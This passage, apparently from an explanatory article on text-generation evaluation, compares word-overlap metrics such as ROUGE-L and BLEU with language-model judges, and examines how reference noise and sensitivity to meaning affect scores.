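| GPT-5.4, told to flag anything the reference doesn't support | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, told to flag contradictions and false details | 0.72 |

The first five results are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same answers they scored. The best thresholds for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. At these thresholds, ROUGE-L mostly erred in the opposite direction, by accepting false answers.

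GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers with the first instruction and 76 with the second. The first instruction would be reasonable for a summary, because the article should contain everything the summary states. But a one-word reference answer doesn't contain everything that is true about the question, so a detail missing from it isn't evidence of an error. A capable judge can therefore produce bad labels if it treats a reference as a complete source.

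### Two separate failures

Noise in the references and word overlap's insensitivity to meaning can each occur without the other. An example from Priyanka and colleagues shows only the second problem. The graph gives Austrian German as the language of Austria, and one of the three clean references is "The language in Austria is Austrian German." GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria." By hand count, its best ROUGE-L F₁ against the three references is 0.40. The false sentence "The language in Australia is Austrian German" would score 0.86.

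*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and changed only the model that wrote the reference. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU was right over 72% of the time. With one from a very small model, it was right 60.9% of the time, less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer (65.1%). The difference came from the references, but they varied in length and style as well as accuracy.

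Valjakka and colleagues found that replacing ROUGE-L with a well-instructed GPT-5.4 raised agreement with people from 0.43 to 0.72, even though the references stayed the same. Some of that gain probably came from GPT-5.4's own knowledge, which let it check details that the references didn't cover.

Cleaning the references, or giving less weight to their unsupported parts as PARENT does, addresses the noise, but metrics that count matching words still can't tell a factual error, such as writing "Australia" for "Austria", from a harmless change of wording.

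### What reference-based scores are still good for

BLEU and ROUGE remain useful for measuring wording. T5-large's lead on WebNLG 2017 reflects a real similarity to human-written descriptions, which matters to anyone who wants text in an established style. Language-model judges weren't a clear alternative here. Priyanka and colleagues also had them rate fluency, but the ratings differed more between the two judges than between the systems, so the researchers drew no conclusion from them.

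References are most useful for measuring coverage in summarisation, where a good reference shows which facts belong in the summary and the article alone does not. When the text should describe all of a small graph, it is better to check the text for each triple. METEOR, which weights recall more heavily than precision, gave T5-large and Gemma 4 the same score on WebNLG 2017, although the judge found that T5-large covered less of the graph.

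Good references can also make a simple metric competitive with a trained model. With five references from language models, BLEU matched human preferences 74.2% of the time in the chatbot test, compared with 77.6% for a 27-billion-parameter model trained to predict such preferences. Combining BLEU with a trained model worked better than using either alone. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways.

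Newer metrics aren't always better. On Mistral's answers, ROUGE separated right from wrong better than BERTScore, with a ROC AUC of 0.825 against the judge's labels, compared with 0.730 for BERTScore. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that simple measures such as word overlap beat most trained metrics on this unfamiliar kind of text. In the same study, language-model judges marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model.
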